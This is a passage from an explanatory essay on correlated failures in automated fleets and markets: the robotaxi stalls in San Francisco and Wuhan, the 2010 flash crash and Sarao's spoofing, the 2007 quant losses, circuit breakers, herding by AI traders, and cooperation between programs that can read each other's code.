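In a real fleet, unlike in the example, a waiting car sends no new requests. This eventually limits the backlog, but only because so many cars are standing still. Standing cars can also slow nearby traffic and put other cars in situations where they need help, which would make the surge worse. Waymo's figures don't show how strong that effect was.

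The blackout was a common cause that made the cars' stops more correlated, even though each car followed the same cautious rule as on any other day. The cars also stopped close together. Tyler Cervini, a resident, told Fortune that five Waymos were crowding the intersection outside his apartment and that his Uber driver had to swerve between them to pick him up.

In the same article, Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, called the event an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars. He thought Waymo should have suspended service as soon as the cars began having trouble. That criticism is fair, but the software's design was also at fault. Although the cars worked as intended, their designers had given them no option except to keep waiting when they received no reply.

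### What the emergency crews experienced

Waymo wrote in its filing that it knew of two cars that emergency crews had moved, and that it could not speculate about the crews' experience. The city described a much worse situation at a public hearing on March 2, 2026. Mary Ellen Carroll, who runs the city's Department of Emergency Management, said officials had called Waymo's hotline for emergency crews 31 times. One employee spent 53 minutes on hold. Carroll complained that emergency crews were becoming "a default roadside assistance for these vehicles". According to The Voice of San Francisco, Mayor Daniel Lurie eventually contacted Waymo's executives directly.

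At the same hearing, a deputy fire chief said a Waymo had encroached on an emergency scene and a firefighter had to leave other work to deal with it. City officials said people had to move more than 60 Waymos by hand (Wang, 2026, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*).

The number 60 is consistent with Waymo's filing. If more than 96 percent of 1,593 stops ended with the car driving on, at most 63 ended with a retrieval. The two sides therefore probably agree on how many cars needed moving but disagree about who moved them. Waymo's total includes cars that were already parked out of traffic, and its own staff may have collected many of them. But counting the cars that crews moved leaves out much of the burden on the city, including the 53 minutes on hold and the time fire trucks spent behind stopped cars.

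Waymo's representatives took "full responsibility for the communication gaps." They said they had not suspended service sooner because their policy was to let riders finish their trips and because the power company's estimates of when power would return had been too optimistic. Supervisor Bilal Mahmood, who co-led the hearing, compared the 53 minutes with the 30 seconds that a new state law allows for answering such calls. The law also lets emergency crews order robotaxis to stay out of an area.

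### A hundred cars in Wuhan

Apollo Go, the robotaxi service of the Chinese internet company Baidu, had more than 1,000 cars in Wuhan. According to Caixin's *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026), cars began stalling at 8:57 pm on March 31. Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026) reports that a traffic police officer put the number of stopped cars at 100 or more. Some stopped in the middle of expressways, and other drivers ran into a few of them, but police reported no injuries.

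In Wang's *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* (2026), passenger Lu Guanggu recalls being stranded on an elevated ring road. The doors opened, but Lu stayed inside because heavy traffic was passing nearby. After about half an hour, Lu heard a recorded message attributing the stop to a "network issue". The trip, which usually takes 20 minutes, took nearly two hours.

Police called the cause a "system failure". In July, 凤凰网科技's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), an article on a Chinese technology news site, reported more specifically that the cars had lost contact with Baidu's cloud computers, which triggered their *minimal risk strategy*, the procedure a self-driving car follows when it can't continue normally. In this case, the procedure was to stop where they were.

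Neither Baidu nor the authorities have confirmed this. Wuhan's transport bureau promised on April 2 to publish the results of its investigation, but the police's preliminary explanation appears to be the only official one so far. Baidu had not disclosed the cause or its fixes by early September, according to FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026).

A lost connection is nevertheless the best-supported explanation. A customer service agent told another passenger that the network had failed. Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University, also considered a communication breakdown more likely than a fault in the driving software, because so many cars stopped at the same time. Lu's experience also supports this explanation, because the car could apparently still drive. It pulled off the main carriageway once the in-car emergency call system responded.

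If this explanation is right, the cars treated a lost connection like a much more serious fault. A car whose cameras have failed may have to stop at once, because driving without them is more dangerous than stopping in a traffic lane. But the cameras and steering still work in a car that has only lost its connection. Zhu thought the cars should ideally have pulled over.

The companies also had different amounts of time to react. In San Francisco, nearly an hour passed between the surge in requests and the suspension of service, and managers could have used that time to recall the cars. In Wuhan, many of the cars apparently stopped almost together, before anyone could intervene.

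### Suspension and partial return

Apollo Go suspended its Wuhan service on April 1. Gioino (2026) reported in *China stopped issuing new robotaxi licenses over a glitch* that the Chinese government stopped issuing new permits for self-driving cars nationwide a few weeks later. Robotaxi companies couldn't add cars, start new tests or expand to more cities. The government allowed permits again in July, according to San Vicente (2026) in *La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis*.

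The freeze also held back Baidu's competitors, whose cars had not stopped. This was a defensible precaution while nobody knew whether other fleets had the same weakness. If the cause had been published, however, other companies could have checked their own systems for it, and those without the weakness would have had a stronger case for an exemption.

Apollo Go's service had also stopped in several other cities. 王 (2026) reported in *趴窝60天后，武汉人呼唤萝卜快跑* that by late June the company was operating normally in Shenzhen, Chongqing, Chengdu and Suzhou, but not in Nanjing, Hefei or Wuhan. The service returned to parts of Wuhan in August, mostly on suburban roads. FintecDaily found that users in one district could get rides, while users in a neighboring district waited a long time without getting a car.

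### Rules for a car without help

China finished drafting a mandatory safety standard for self-driving cars on June 16, less than three months after the Wuhan stoppage. The draft allowed remote assistance but did not let the driving system depend on it. According to 王, if the connection became unstable or remote help failed, the car had to handle the situation with its own computer, for example by stopping safely.

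The authorities issued the standard, GB 44721-2026, on July 30, and it takes effect on July 1, 2027. It covers Level 3 systems, which need a human driver who can take over on request, and Level 4 systems, which do not. The final text also covers remote assistance, according to TechNode. The standard regulates when the minimal risk strategy begins and how the car carries it out, according to the industry ministry's summary in 央视新闻's *《智能网联汽车 自动驾驶系统安全要求》强制性国家标准正式发布* (2026).

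A rule that requires a car to handle a lost connection by itself must also specify where the car may stop, because otherwise the car could comply by stopping in the middle of an expressway. An earlier draft for Level 3 cars, from February, came closer to doing so. Caixin's *China Raises Safety Bar for Level 3 Autonomous Cars* (2026) reports that if the human driver didn't respond, the car's minimal risk strategy could move it to a place where it would not hinder traffic.

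The final standard also requires a system to be at least as safe as a competent and attentive human driver. This is a sensible minimum for one car, but it doesn't address the risk of a whole fleet stopping. A fleet could meet the standard on average and still have a hundred cars stop on one evening, which would be very unlikely with a hundred attentive drivers.

Local rules have a similar gap. *Chinese Automated Driving Standards* (2026), an online guide, describes new Shanghai rules for test and demonstration vehicles that require operators to send staff to a stranded driverless car within 15 minutes. One crew on call may be enough for occasional breakdowns, but if 100 cars stop together, the operator needs enough crews to send to all of them in that time.

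### Recalling and correcting a whole fleet

Central control also helped Waymo limit the damage in San Francisco. The company could stop accepting riders across the whole fleet, direct cars to pull over, and bring them back to its depots in waves. Recalling every car at once could have made the queue longer, because returning cars might have had to cross more dark signals and send more requests. A city has no comparable way to clear hundreds of human drivers off its streets.

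After the blackout, Waymo could also correct every car's behavior with a software update, whereas human drivers who handle dark signals badly have to learn one at a time, and many never will.

Waymo told the hearing that its cars had 88 percent fewer crashes causing serious injury or worse in San Francisco than human drivers did. If that figure is roughly right, removing the fleet to prevent another evening of blocked streets could lead to more injuries overall. It is better to keep the fleet and make its cars less dependent on services that can fail for all of them at once.

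### Which remedies would have helped?

Some of the proposed remedies help when the staff are overloaded but not when the connection fails:

| Remedy | Too many requests | Lost connection |
|---|---|---|
| Marking a region as blacked out | Yes | Only for cars that received the notice earlier |
| Alert when requests surge | Yes, if managers act on it | No |
| More remote staff | Yes | No |
| Safe fallback in the car | Yes | Yes |
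| Updating a few cars first | Only if an update caused the surge | Only if an update caused the failure |

Waymo has adopted the first two. It can now notify its cars of a regional blackout, so they do not need to contact an assistant at every dark signal. In the queue example, cutting requests from 30 to 15 a minute would shorten the wait from many minutes to two seconds, so reducing requests is the most effective remedy for a blackout.

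Connected cars should also treat a reassuring message like this notice with caution, because it lets a car skip a check it would otherwise make. If someone at Waymo marked the wrong area, or an attacker forged the notice, every car there would receive the same error. The risk is acceptable if a car acts on the notice only when its own cameras also show a dark signal and still treats the intersection as a four-way stop.

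The surge alert is meant to bring managers in earlier. In the example, 50 cars would be waiting after five minutes, with a delay of two and a half minutes. After 55 minutes, roughly the time Waymo took to suspend service, 550 cars would be waiting, with a delay of more than 27 minutes. But Waymo already knew that afternoon that signals were failing and that its own buildings had lost power. It still had to decide to stop service while people wanted rides. A threshold set in advance would make that decision easier, much as stock exchanges decide, before prices start to fall, when they will pause trading.

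Mahmood urged Waymo to hire more remote staff. The company told the hearing that it had about 70 remote assistants, in Arizona, Michigan and the Philippines. Shanghai's rules require one remote safety officer per car by default, or at least one for every three cars with official approval. For the 829 cars in San Francisco, even the lower ratio would require 277 officers. The comparison is rough, because a safety officer supervises particular cars, while Waymo's assistants answer questions from whichever car needs help. Still, about 70 assistants serving cars in several cities had little spare capacity for a surge in requests.

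Most of the extra staff would be idle on an ordinary day, so a company has a reason to employ few of them. People trained for other jobs could join them in an emergency. SAE International's *AVSC Best Practice for ADS Remote Assistance Training and Human Factors* (2026) offers guidance on training and qualifying remote assistants, which could help a company prepare these people.

A safe fallback in the car is the only remedy in the table that would work in both situations regardless of cause. For example, a car that gets no reply within 30 seconds could treat an intersection whose traffic lights are out as a four-way stop and cross if the way is clearly free, or otherwise pull over before reaching it. On an elevated road without a shoulder, it could continue slowly to the next exit. Some cars would then act without the human check their software had requested, so a few might make mistakes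 an assistant would have caught. That risk has to be weighed against the danger of leaving hundreds of cars in the road.

However, the cars share this fallback rule, so a hundred that lose their connection together may all head for the same exit or stretch of curb. Engineers therefore need to test the fallback by cutting the connection to many cars at once, in simulation or on a closed road.

Changes to the fallback, like other updates, should go to a few cars first. Suppose an update contains a fault that stops a car once in every 1,000 days of driving. A three-day trial with 10 cars has only a 3 percent chance of revealing it, while a week-long trial with 100 cars has about a 50 percent chance. Both trials would probably miss a fault that appears only in a blackout, unless the power failed during the trial.

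## Trading programs and flash crashes

Rival firms' trading programs have no common operator, unlike the cars in a robotaxi fleet, and they send each other no messages. They can still fail together because they all react to the same prices. On the afternoon of May 6, 2010, the main US stock indexes fell by 5 to 6 percent in less than five minutes and recovered most of the loss within about a quarter of an hour. Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2016) note in *The Flash Crash* that no economic news could explain such a sudden and brief fall.

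The fall began in the market for the E-mini, a contract whose value follows the S&P 500 index of large US companies. One contract was worth about $55,000 at the time. Investors use E-minis to bet on the whole stock market or to protect themselves against losses on shares they own.

E-minis trade only electronically, on the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME). A trader sends the exchange an order to buy or sell at a certain price, and unmatched orders wait in the *order book*. The exchange shows everyone the waiting orders at the ten best buy prices and ten best sell prices, without traders' names. When a program sells 500 contracts, every other program in the market can therefore see the sale, whether or not the seller's owner wants them to.

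The shared order book lets an investor sell immediately, at close to the last price, without looking for a buyer. Since buyers and sellers rarely arrive at the same moment, this depends on intermediaries who buy from the seller and sell to a buyer a little later. The fastest intermediaries are *high-frequency traders*, whose programs trade very often and rarely hold contracts for long. An investor can therefore sell quickly only while intermediaries expect to resell the contracts.

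Prices also connect one market to another. If E-minis fall and the shares in the index do not, some traders will buy the cheaper E-minis and sell the shares until their prices match again. So a large sale of E-minis in Chicago can push down share prices in New York.

### Thirty-six minutes in May 2010

The staffs of two US regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission, reconstructed the crash in a joint report in September 2010. *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2010) and *Positive Feedback and the Flash Crash* (Marron, 2010) quote the report at length.

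At 2:32 pm, a mutual fund company, identified in news reports as Waddell & Reed, began to sell 75,000 E-minis, worth $4.1 billion, to protect shares it owned. Its program aimed to sell 9 percent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of the price or how quickly the 75,000 sold. The table is based on the joint report, with the Accenture prices taken from Aldrich and colleagues and the 3 percent fall from FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*.

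| Time (Eastern) | Event |
|---|---|
| 2:32 | The program starts to sell |
| 2:41–2:44 | High-frequency traders, who have built up about 3,300 contracts, sell about 2,000 of them. The E-mini falls by about 3 percent |
| 2:45:13–2:45:27 | High-frequency traders make about 49 percent of all trades, over 27,000 contracts, but add only about 200 to their holdings |
| 2:45:28 | Fewer than 1,050 contracts of buy orders remain, less than 1 percent of the number at the start of the day. The exchange's computer halts E-mini trading for five seconds |
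| 2:45:33 | Trading resumes. The price steadies and soon begins to rise |
| 2:49 | Accenture shares, at $39.98 three minutes earlier, trade at one cent |
| 3:08 | The E-mini is almost back at its earlier price |

In the seconds before the halt, high-frequency traders were largely selling to one another, which the regulators called a "hot potato" effect. This made the market look busy even though few buyers wanted to keep what they bought.

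By 2:45, the program had sold about 35,000 contracts. It sold the other 40,000 in the next few minutes, while the price was recovering. The size of the sale therefore can't explain the fall by itself, since the market absorbed the larger part of it once enough buyers had returned.

The sale was unusually fast. Within the previous year, the same company had made a sale at least as large, using manual trading and programs that also factored in price and time. The first 75,000 contracts of that earlier sale took more than five hours, or fewer than 250 a minute. On May 6, the whole sale took about 20 minutes, an average of 3,750 contracts a minute.

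### A rule that sells faster as volume rises

Selling a fixed share of trading volume is less cautious than it sounds. The program sells less when the market is quiet, but its own sales count toward the volume, as do the trades of everyone who resells its contracts.

An example with invented numbers shows what can happen. Suppose other investors trade 10,000 contracts a minute, and each contract the program sells changes hands k times before it reaches somebody who wants to keep it. Then

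volume this minute = 10,000 + k × 0.09 × volume last minute

| Minute | Program sells (k = 5) | Total volume (k = 5) | Program sells (k = 15) | Total volume (k = 15) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 900 | 14,500 | 900 | 23,500 |
| 2 | 1,305 | 16,525 | 2,115 | 41,725 |
| 3 | 1,487 | 17,436 | 3,755 | 66,329 |
| 4 | 1,569 | 17,846 | 5,970 | 99,544 |

If each contract changes hands five times, total volume levels off at about 18,200 contracts a minute and the program's sales at about 1,640. If each changes hands 15 times, the program's sales grow by more than a third every minute until it runs out of contracts or something interrupts it. The threshold between these outcomes is 1/0.09, or about 11 changes of hands.

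The program is the same in both cases, and only the other traders' behavior differs. A company that tested the program on calm days would see volume level off and might reasonably conclude that the program was safe. A robotaxi company can draw a similarly mistaken conclusion about its remote staff from small blackouts.

The value of k on May 6 is unknown. Kirilenko and colleagues found that total trading in the 36 minutes was about 14 times the size of the sale, and that volume per minute was nearly eight times as high as earlier in the day. Most of the trading was therefore in excess of the earlier rate, but the program can't have caused all of the increase, because other investors were also selling heavily. A minimum price or a maximum number of contracts per minute would have broken the loop whatever the value of k.

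### Did high-frequency traders cause the fall?

Many people blamed high-frequency traders. In a survey the following month, over 80 percent of US retail advisors named "overreliance on computer systems and high-frequency trading" as the main contributor to that day's swings.

Kirilenko and colleagues had confidential records of every E-mini trade from May 3 to May 6, with account numbers. Of the 15,422 accounts that traded on May 6, they classified 16 as high-frequency traders and 179 as market makers, slower intermediaries who also seldom held large positions for long. The 16 high-frequency accounts made up 34 percent of trading volume in the previous three days and 29 percent on the day of the crash.

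The researchers then measured, second by second, how each group's holdings changed with the price. High-frequency traders usually bought as the price rose and sold as it fell, and this pattern barely changed during the crash, while the market makers' pattern did change. Together, the two groups never held a net position of more than 6,000 contracts, so they could not have absorbed a sale of 75,000.

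High-frequency traders' ordinary behavior can still make a fall in prices steeper. When only a few buy orders remain at the best price, their programs sell to those buyers first and then place their own buy orders at the next price down. In the three days before the crash, high-frequency traders made 34 percent of the sales that filled waiting buy orders, but 55 percent of such sales in the last 100 contracts before a price drop. This costs slower traders a little money in a calm market, but in a falling market it uses up the remaining buy orders sooner and gives market makers a reason to withdraw.

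On May 6, the fast traders' share of those last 100 contracts fell to 39 percent, but prices dropped about three times as often as on an average day earlier that week. In a 2014 revision, Kirilenko and colleagues concluded that high-frequency traders "did not cause the Flash Crash, but contributed to it". In the published version, they claimed only that the trading pattern had not changed, and warned that holdings and prices influence each other.

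The fast traders' unchanged pattern makes it unlikely that they set off the crash by doing something unusual, but it doesn't show what would have happened without them. Their normal trading could still have contributed to the crash, just as drivers who always follow too closely can contribute to a pileup.

### Sarao's orders

In April 2015, British police arrested Navinder Sarao, who traded E-minis from his parents' house in west London. The CFTC (2015) accused him of contributing to the crash by *spoofing*, which in trading means placing orders intending to cancel them.

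According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Plea Agreement* (2016), one of Sarao's programs typically placed five large sell orders at prices slightly above the best one on offer. When the market moved, the program moved the orders with it, usually within half a second, so they stayed visible but were very unlikely to be filled. Other traders saw what looked like a large supply and lowered their prices, which let Sarao buy cheaply.

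A false order is harder to detect than a false position report from a car because it is a valid order from an authorized trader, and the exchange would execute it if the price suddenly jumped. It is false only because the trader intends to cancel it, and honest traders also cancel orders.

Sarao pleaded guilty in 2016 to wire fraud and spoofing. He admitted that he switched the program on about 14 times on the day of the crash, and that while it ran, its orders averaged more than 20 percent of all the sell orders in the book. In a settlement with the CFTC (2016), he also admitted that he had manipulated the E-mini's price that day. A judge sentenced him to a year of home detention, after he had spent four months in jail. The sentence was light because he had helped the government catch other spoofers, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Trader blamed for 2010 'flash crash' gets no jail for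 spoofing* (2020).

Sarao was guilty, but that doesn't show how much he contributed to the crash. Aldrich and colleagues examined every change to the order book, millisecond by millisecond, and found almost no connection between orders far from the best price and later price movements. They thought it "highly unlikely" that his orders caused the crash, and found the regulators' original explanation consistent with the data.

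The timing also suggests that Sarao's orders played a limited role. According to the criminal complaint, reprinted in BrokeAndBroker's *FULL TEXT Criminal Complaint in USA v. Sarao Flash Crash Case*, the main run of false orders lasted from 11:17 to 1:40. Those times appear to be in Chicago time, which would mean the run ended at 2:40 in New York, just before the steepest part of the fall. The CFTC responded that by then the orders had already helped to unbalance the order book.

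Sarao's profit is consistent with orders far from the best price hardly mattering. He admitted to making at least $9.7 million from this program over about 3,653 uses, or about $2,650 per use. A trader holding some 210 contracts can earn that much when the price moves by the smallest step the exchange allows, which is worth $12.50 per contract. Sarao could therefore have manipulated prices profitably without moving them nearly enough to cause a crash.

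Aldrich and colleagues concede that they can't rule out a larger role for Sarao. Some trading programs may have stopped buying because of signals they detected deep in the order book. Only the programs' owners could confirm this, and their code is secret. On the available evidence, Sarao probably made a fragile market slightly worse.

### A slower crash in August 2007

This kind of failure can also happen slowly. In the week of August 6, 2007, a group of hedge funds that chose their shares by formula suffered record losses over several days. These funds bought shares that their formulas rated as cheap and bet against those rated as expensive. A fall in the whole market would cost them money on the shares they had bought and earn it back on the shares they had bet against.

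But many of the formulas were similar, so the funds held similar portfolios. When one fund closed its positions, it sold shares that the others owned, which pushed those prices down, and bought back shares that the others were betting against, which pushed those prices up. Both price changes cost the other funds money, even if the market as a whole hardly moved.

In *What Happened To The Quants In August 2007?*, Khandani and Lo (2007) suggested that a large fund or a bank's trading desk had to sell quickly, possibly because a lender demanded more collateral, and that its sales put pressure on other funds. They inferred this from hedge fund data and simulated portfolios, so it remains a hypothesis.

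Borrowed money makes this pressure much stronger. Suppose a fund has $10 million of its own and $70 million of borrowed money, and its lender lets it hold shares worth up to eight times its own money. If its $80 million of shares lose 2 percent, it has $8.4 million of its own left and may hold only $67.2 million in shares. It has to sell $11.2 million worth, about a seventh of what it owns. That sale lowers the price of those shares, and some of the other funds that hold them will then reach their own limits.

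In a later paper, Khandani and Lo used records of individual trades to date the selling more precisely. They found signs of a small wave of selling between 10:45 and 11:30 am on August 1, and a larger one from the opening of trading until 1 pm on August 6. From August 8, intermediaries temporarily withdrew some of the money they used to buy from sellers in a hurry. Khandani and Lo estimate that funds began closing such positions in July and continued until the end of the year.

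Fund managers had days to work out what was happening, while traders on May 6, 2010, had minutes. But the fund managers couldn't see one another's holdings, so a manager who was losing money could not easily tell whether the formula had stopped working or a rival was selling the same shares. Slower trading gives people more time to think but doesn't reveal what their rivals hold.

### Sell first or be left behind

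Even a manager who believed that prices would recover might have sold. Suppose two funds hold the same shares, worth 100 to each fund if both wait for the trouble to pass. Fund A's result comes first:

| | B holds | B sells |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds** | 100, 100 | 80, 95 |
| **A sells** | 95, 80 | 88, 88 |

If B holds, A does best by holding too. If B sells, A gets 80 by holding and 88 by selling. Both funds would prefer that both hold, but with these numbers, holding is better for A only if the chance that B also holds is at least 8/13, or about 62 percent. A sudden fall in price can push A's estimate of that chance below this level. A then sells, which gives B the same reason to sell.

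Unlike in the prisoner's dilemma, neither fund gains by selling while the other holds, so a credible promise to hold would be enough to keep both from selling. But rival funds have little reason to trust each other's promises, and a fund whose lender is demanding money may have to sell anyway.

### Stopping everyone at once

A *circuit breaker* is a rule that halts trading when prices move too far or too fast. It stops everyone at the same moment, so no fund has to trust another to wait. The five-second halt on May 6 was a small example. The CME's computer triggered it because filling the next orders would have moved the price by more than 6 index points, or about half a percent.

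During such a halt, traders can place, change or cancel orders, but the exchange doesn't execute them. It then reopens with an auction in which everyone trades at the same price. Suppose buyers want 100 contracts at $100 and another 100 at $90, and two funds each want to sell 100. In ordinary trading, the faster fund gets $100 and the slower one gets $90. In an auction, both get $90, so neither gains by being first. If another buyer arrives during the halt and offers to buy 100 contracts at $98, both funds get $98.

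As the example shows, a trading halt always removes the reward for speed, but it raises the price only if it brings in new buyers. A fund that expects none still has a reason to sell.

Kirilenko and colleagues recommended wider use of short halts with coordinated reopenings, and the E-mini's recovery right after the halt seems to support this. Aldrich and colleagues doubt that the halt alone caused the recovery. As the crash began, reports of trades in a large fund that tracks the S&P 500 arrived later and later. When the delay reached 90 seconds, the reporting system began labeling the trades as late, and the recovery followed immediately. Traders may have withdrawn because their data looked wrong, then returned when they learned why. This would make the data feed another common cause of the crash, but the researchers call the finding preliminary, and the delays may have been only a result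 of heavy trading.

The halt also covered only the E-mini, and halting one market doesn't protect people in another whose prices depend on it. Shares continued to trade. More than three minutes after the E-mini had begun to recover, Accenture's share price fell to one cent. Between 2:40 and 3:00, investors made over 20,000 trades in more than 300 shares and funds at prices at least 60 percent away from those of 2:40. Many were small investors with *stop-loss orders*, which tell a broker to sell automatically once a price falls to a certain level. These orders are meant to limit losses, but they set no minimum price, so they can sell shares for almost nothing if the only buyer left offers that.

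### When traders see a halt coming

A halt can also create the rush to sell that it is supposed to prevent. Suppose trading will stop for the day if the index falls 7 percent, and the index is already down 6. An investor who needs cash by evening can't risk waiting, so she sells now. Her sale brings the index closer to 7 percent and gives the next investor a stronger reason to hurry. Economists call this the *magnet effect*.

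*The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) mathematically models a market with and without a circuit breaker. In the model, prices swing more and trading surges as the market nears the threshold for a halt, which makes a halt more likely. The paper also reports similar patterns in real market data. A circuit breaker can leave investors better or worse off overall, depending on the circumstances.

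*The magnet effect of circuit breakers and its interactions with price limits* (2020) measured a related pull during a market collapse. For shares with a daily price ceiling, the pull toward that ceiling became six times as strong, by one measure, when the index came within 3 percent of the level that triggers a market-wide halt. However, this result comes from a small group of shares and concerns rising prices rather than a rush to sell.

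China's market-wide circuit breakers are a more direct example. They halted trading on January 4 and 7, 2016, but clearly didn't calm the market. According to *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China*, the halts delayed price adjustment and contributed to volatility. It is hard to know how far prices would have fallen on those days without them.

The strength of the magnet effect probably depends on the details of the rule. Hardly anyone would rush to sell to avoid a five-second halt, but traders have reason to avoid one that might last until the next day. The reason for the fall also matters. On May 6, 2010, there was no bad news for prices to adjust to, so they could recover as soon as buyers returned. Hui Chen, in an interview with MIT Sloan, questioned the need for frequent halts when the market is going through "a major fundamental shock". If companies are worth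 less than the day before, a halt only postpones the fall.

A circuit breaker also moves a dilemma to the people who set its rules. During a halt, an investor who must sell to pay a debt can't, while other investors benefit from the calm. The exchange and its regulators decide between these interests when they choose what triggers a halt and how long it lasts, before they know who will need to sell.

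### Do AI traders follow the crowd?

Programs based on language models may trade differently from the fixed-rule programs of 2010. Treasury & Risk's *AI's Speed Presents Risks to Financial Markets* (2025) reports that Michael Barr, then the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, warned in February 2025 that generative AI could lead to "herding behavior and the concentration of risk". *Herding* means following other traders instead of acting on one's own information.

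Following others is sometimes sensible. Suppose a share will turn out to be worth either 0 or 100, with equal chances, and each trader receives a private hint that is right 70 percent of the time. The first two traders buy, which suggests that both had good hints. If so, the share is worth about 84 on average. A third trader, whose own hint is bad, should lower that estimate to 70:

0.7² × 0.3 / (0.7² × 0.3 + 0.3² × 0.7) = 0.7

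If the price has already risen to 84, the third trader should sell rather than copy the earlier buyers. If the price is still 50, the third trader should buy despite the bad hint. Herding is therefore irrational when the price already reflects what the earlier traders knew, but can be profitable when it does not.

Hansen and Lee (2025), in *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, repeated classic laboratory studies of herding with language models in place of human traders. The models made more rational decisions than people did and relied mainly on their private information instead of market trends. Hansen and Lee conclude that AI trading advice could lead to fewer price bubbles caused by herding.

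The result depended on the instructions. When Hansen and Lee explicitly guided the models to maximize profit, they could get the models to herd when herding was profitable. Real trading firms are likely to give such instructions, and Barr's warning was also about agents told to maximize profit. In other variations, the models showed some human biases, presumably learned from human-written text.

Before the experiment, AI could plausibly have shown less human bias because it is a computer program, or it could have reflected human bias, as the economist Haoyang Liu noted in a discussion of *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI* at a central bank conference. Hansen and Lee were still presenting the work in June 2026, and expected uses of AI in trading to range from advising human traders to trading on its own.

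The experiment measures whether traders copy one another, but traders can also make the same trades without copying. Suppose 100 AI traders each receive a separate hint that is right 70 percent of the time, and each acts on its own hint. If the share is a good one, about 70 will buy and 30 will sell, and many of them can trade with each other. Now suppose all 100 run on the same model and read the same news, so they effectively share one hint. If the share is good, all 100 will buy 70 percent of the time and all 100 will sell 30 percent of the time. When they all sell, they will need buyers from outside the group, even though none of them is copying the others.

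## Programs that can read each other's code

If programs could read each other's code before acting, they could escape some social dilemmas that promises alone can't solve. *Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) gave this idea its standard form. Each player submits a program, which receives the text of the other players' programs and then chooses an action for its owner. The programs are in *program equilibrium* if no player can gain by submitting a different one while the others keep theirs. Trading programs can't read each other this way because firms keep them secret, so rivals have to infer what a program will do from the orders it places.

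Take the two delivery companies that share a narrow street. Each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and leaves the other with 0. Suppose that both companies submit this program:

*If the other program's text is identical to mine, cooperate. Otherwise, defect.*

The texts match, so both programs cooperate and each company gets 3. If company A submits anything else, the texts differ, B's program defects, and A gets 1 at best. A can no longer get 5, because any change to its own program also changes what B's program does. The comparison works like a contract that can be enforced without a court.

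The idea is older than its name. In *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria*, Oesterheld (2022) traces the copy-matching program to a 1984 paper by Preston McAfee. It relies on the fact that a program is both a set of instructions and a file that other programs can read, a basic property of computers that Tennenholtz credits to John von Neumann. People can promise to cooperate if the other person does, but they can't write out their intentions in a form the other person can check.

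### One extra space

Copy-matching fails if the two programs' texts differ by even one character. In the AXRP podcast interview *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium* (2026), Oesterheld gives the example of a programmer who types an extra space. Another programmer might write "if the programs differ, defect; otherwise, cooperate", which means the same thing. Either way, the programs defect against each other and each company gets 1, although both companies wanted to cooperate.

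Two companies that talk beforehand can agree to use exactly the same program text. This is much harder when different people write the programs years apart, especially if the programs also do other work. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) compares a world of programs that cooperate only with exact copies of themselves to a war between incompatible cliques.

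### Cooperating on proof

Barasz and colleagues wanted a program that responds to what the other program does, regardless of how the other program's code is written. Their FairBot searches for a mathematical proof that the other program will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. As long as its proof system proves only true statements, FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it.

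Two FairBots cooperate when they meet. This is not obvious, because each cooperates only if it can prove that the other will, so mutual cooperation and mutual defection both seem consistent. The proof that they cooperate uses a result in logic that Martin Löb published in 1955. Let S be the statement "both programs cooperate".

1. Each program cooperates if it finds a proof that the other does.
2. A proof of S would include a proof that each program cooperates. So if S is provable, both programs can find the proof they need, and S is true.
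3. Step 2 follows from the programs' code and elementary logic. The rules of proof can therefore establish the sentence "if S is provable, then S is true".
4. Löb's theorem states that whenever the rules can establish that sentence about S, they can also establish S itself.
5. S is therefore provable. Both programs find the proof and cooperate.

Step 4 doesn't let us prove every statement, even though "if S is provable, then S is true" holds for every statement S when the rules are reliable. The rules can't prove their own reliability, a limit closely related to Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, so they can prove that sentence only for statements they can prove anyway. They can prove it for the two FairBots because of how the programs are written.

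The proof of Löb's theorem uses a sentence that refers to itself. Let L be the sentence "if L is provable, then S is true".

1. Suppose L is provable. The rules can then also prove that L is provable, by checking the proof. Combined with L itself, this gives a proof of S. So if L is provable, S is provable.
2. The theorem assumes that the rules can establish "if S is provable, then S is true".
3. Together, these two steps show that if L is provable, S is true. This is exactly what L says, so the rules have now proved L.
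4. Since L is provable, S is true, and the rules have proved S.

The argument also works with the two actions swapped. If two programs each cooperate unless they find a proof that the other will defect, they can prove that they will both defect, so they do, even though their rule sounds more generous than FairBot's.

In *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) settled an open problem by proving that FairBot defects against this seemingly generous program, which cooperates. Swapping the labels "cooperate" and "defect" turns each program into the other and every proof into another of the same length, so the two must choose opposite actions. FairBot never cooperates with a defector, so it must be the one that defects.

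A real program can't search for a proof forever. Andrew Critch showed in 2019 that two FairBots that check only proofs up to a certain length still cooperate if each program's limit is high enough. The limits don't have to be equal, and the programs can be written in different programming languages.

FairBot also cooperates with a program that always cooperates, although its owner would earn 5 instead of 3 if it defected. Barasz and colleagues therefore designed PrudentBot, which also requires a proof that the other program would defect against one that always defects. PrudentBot cooperates with itself and with FairBot but defects against unconditional cooperators, which benefits its owner at the expense of theirs.

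### Cooperating on a simulation

Proofs about short programs are feasible, but Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer point out in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) that it may be difficult or impossible to prove what a large neural network will do. A program can avoid this problem by running the other program to see what it does. But if both programs begin by running each other, each simulation starts another one and neither program ever finishes.

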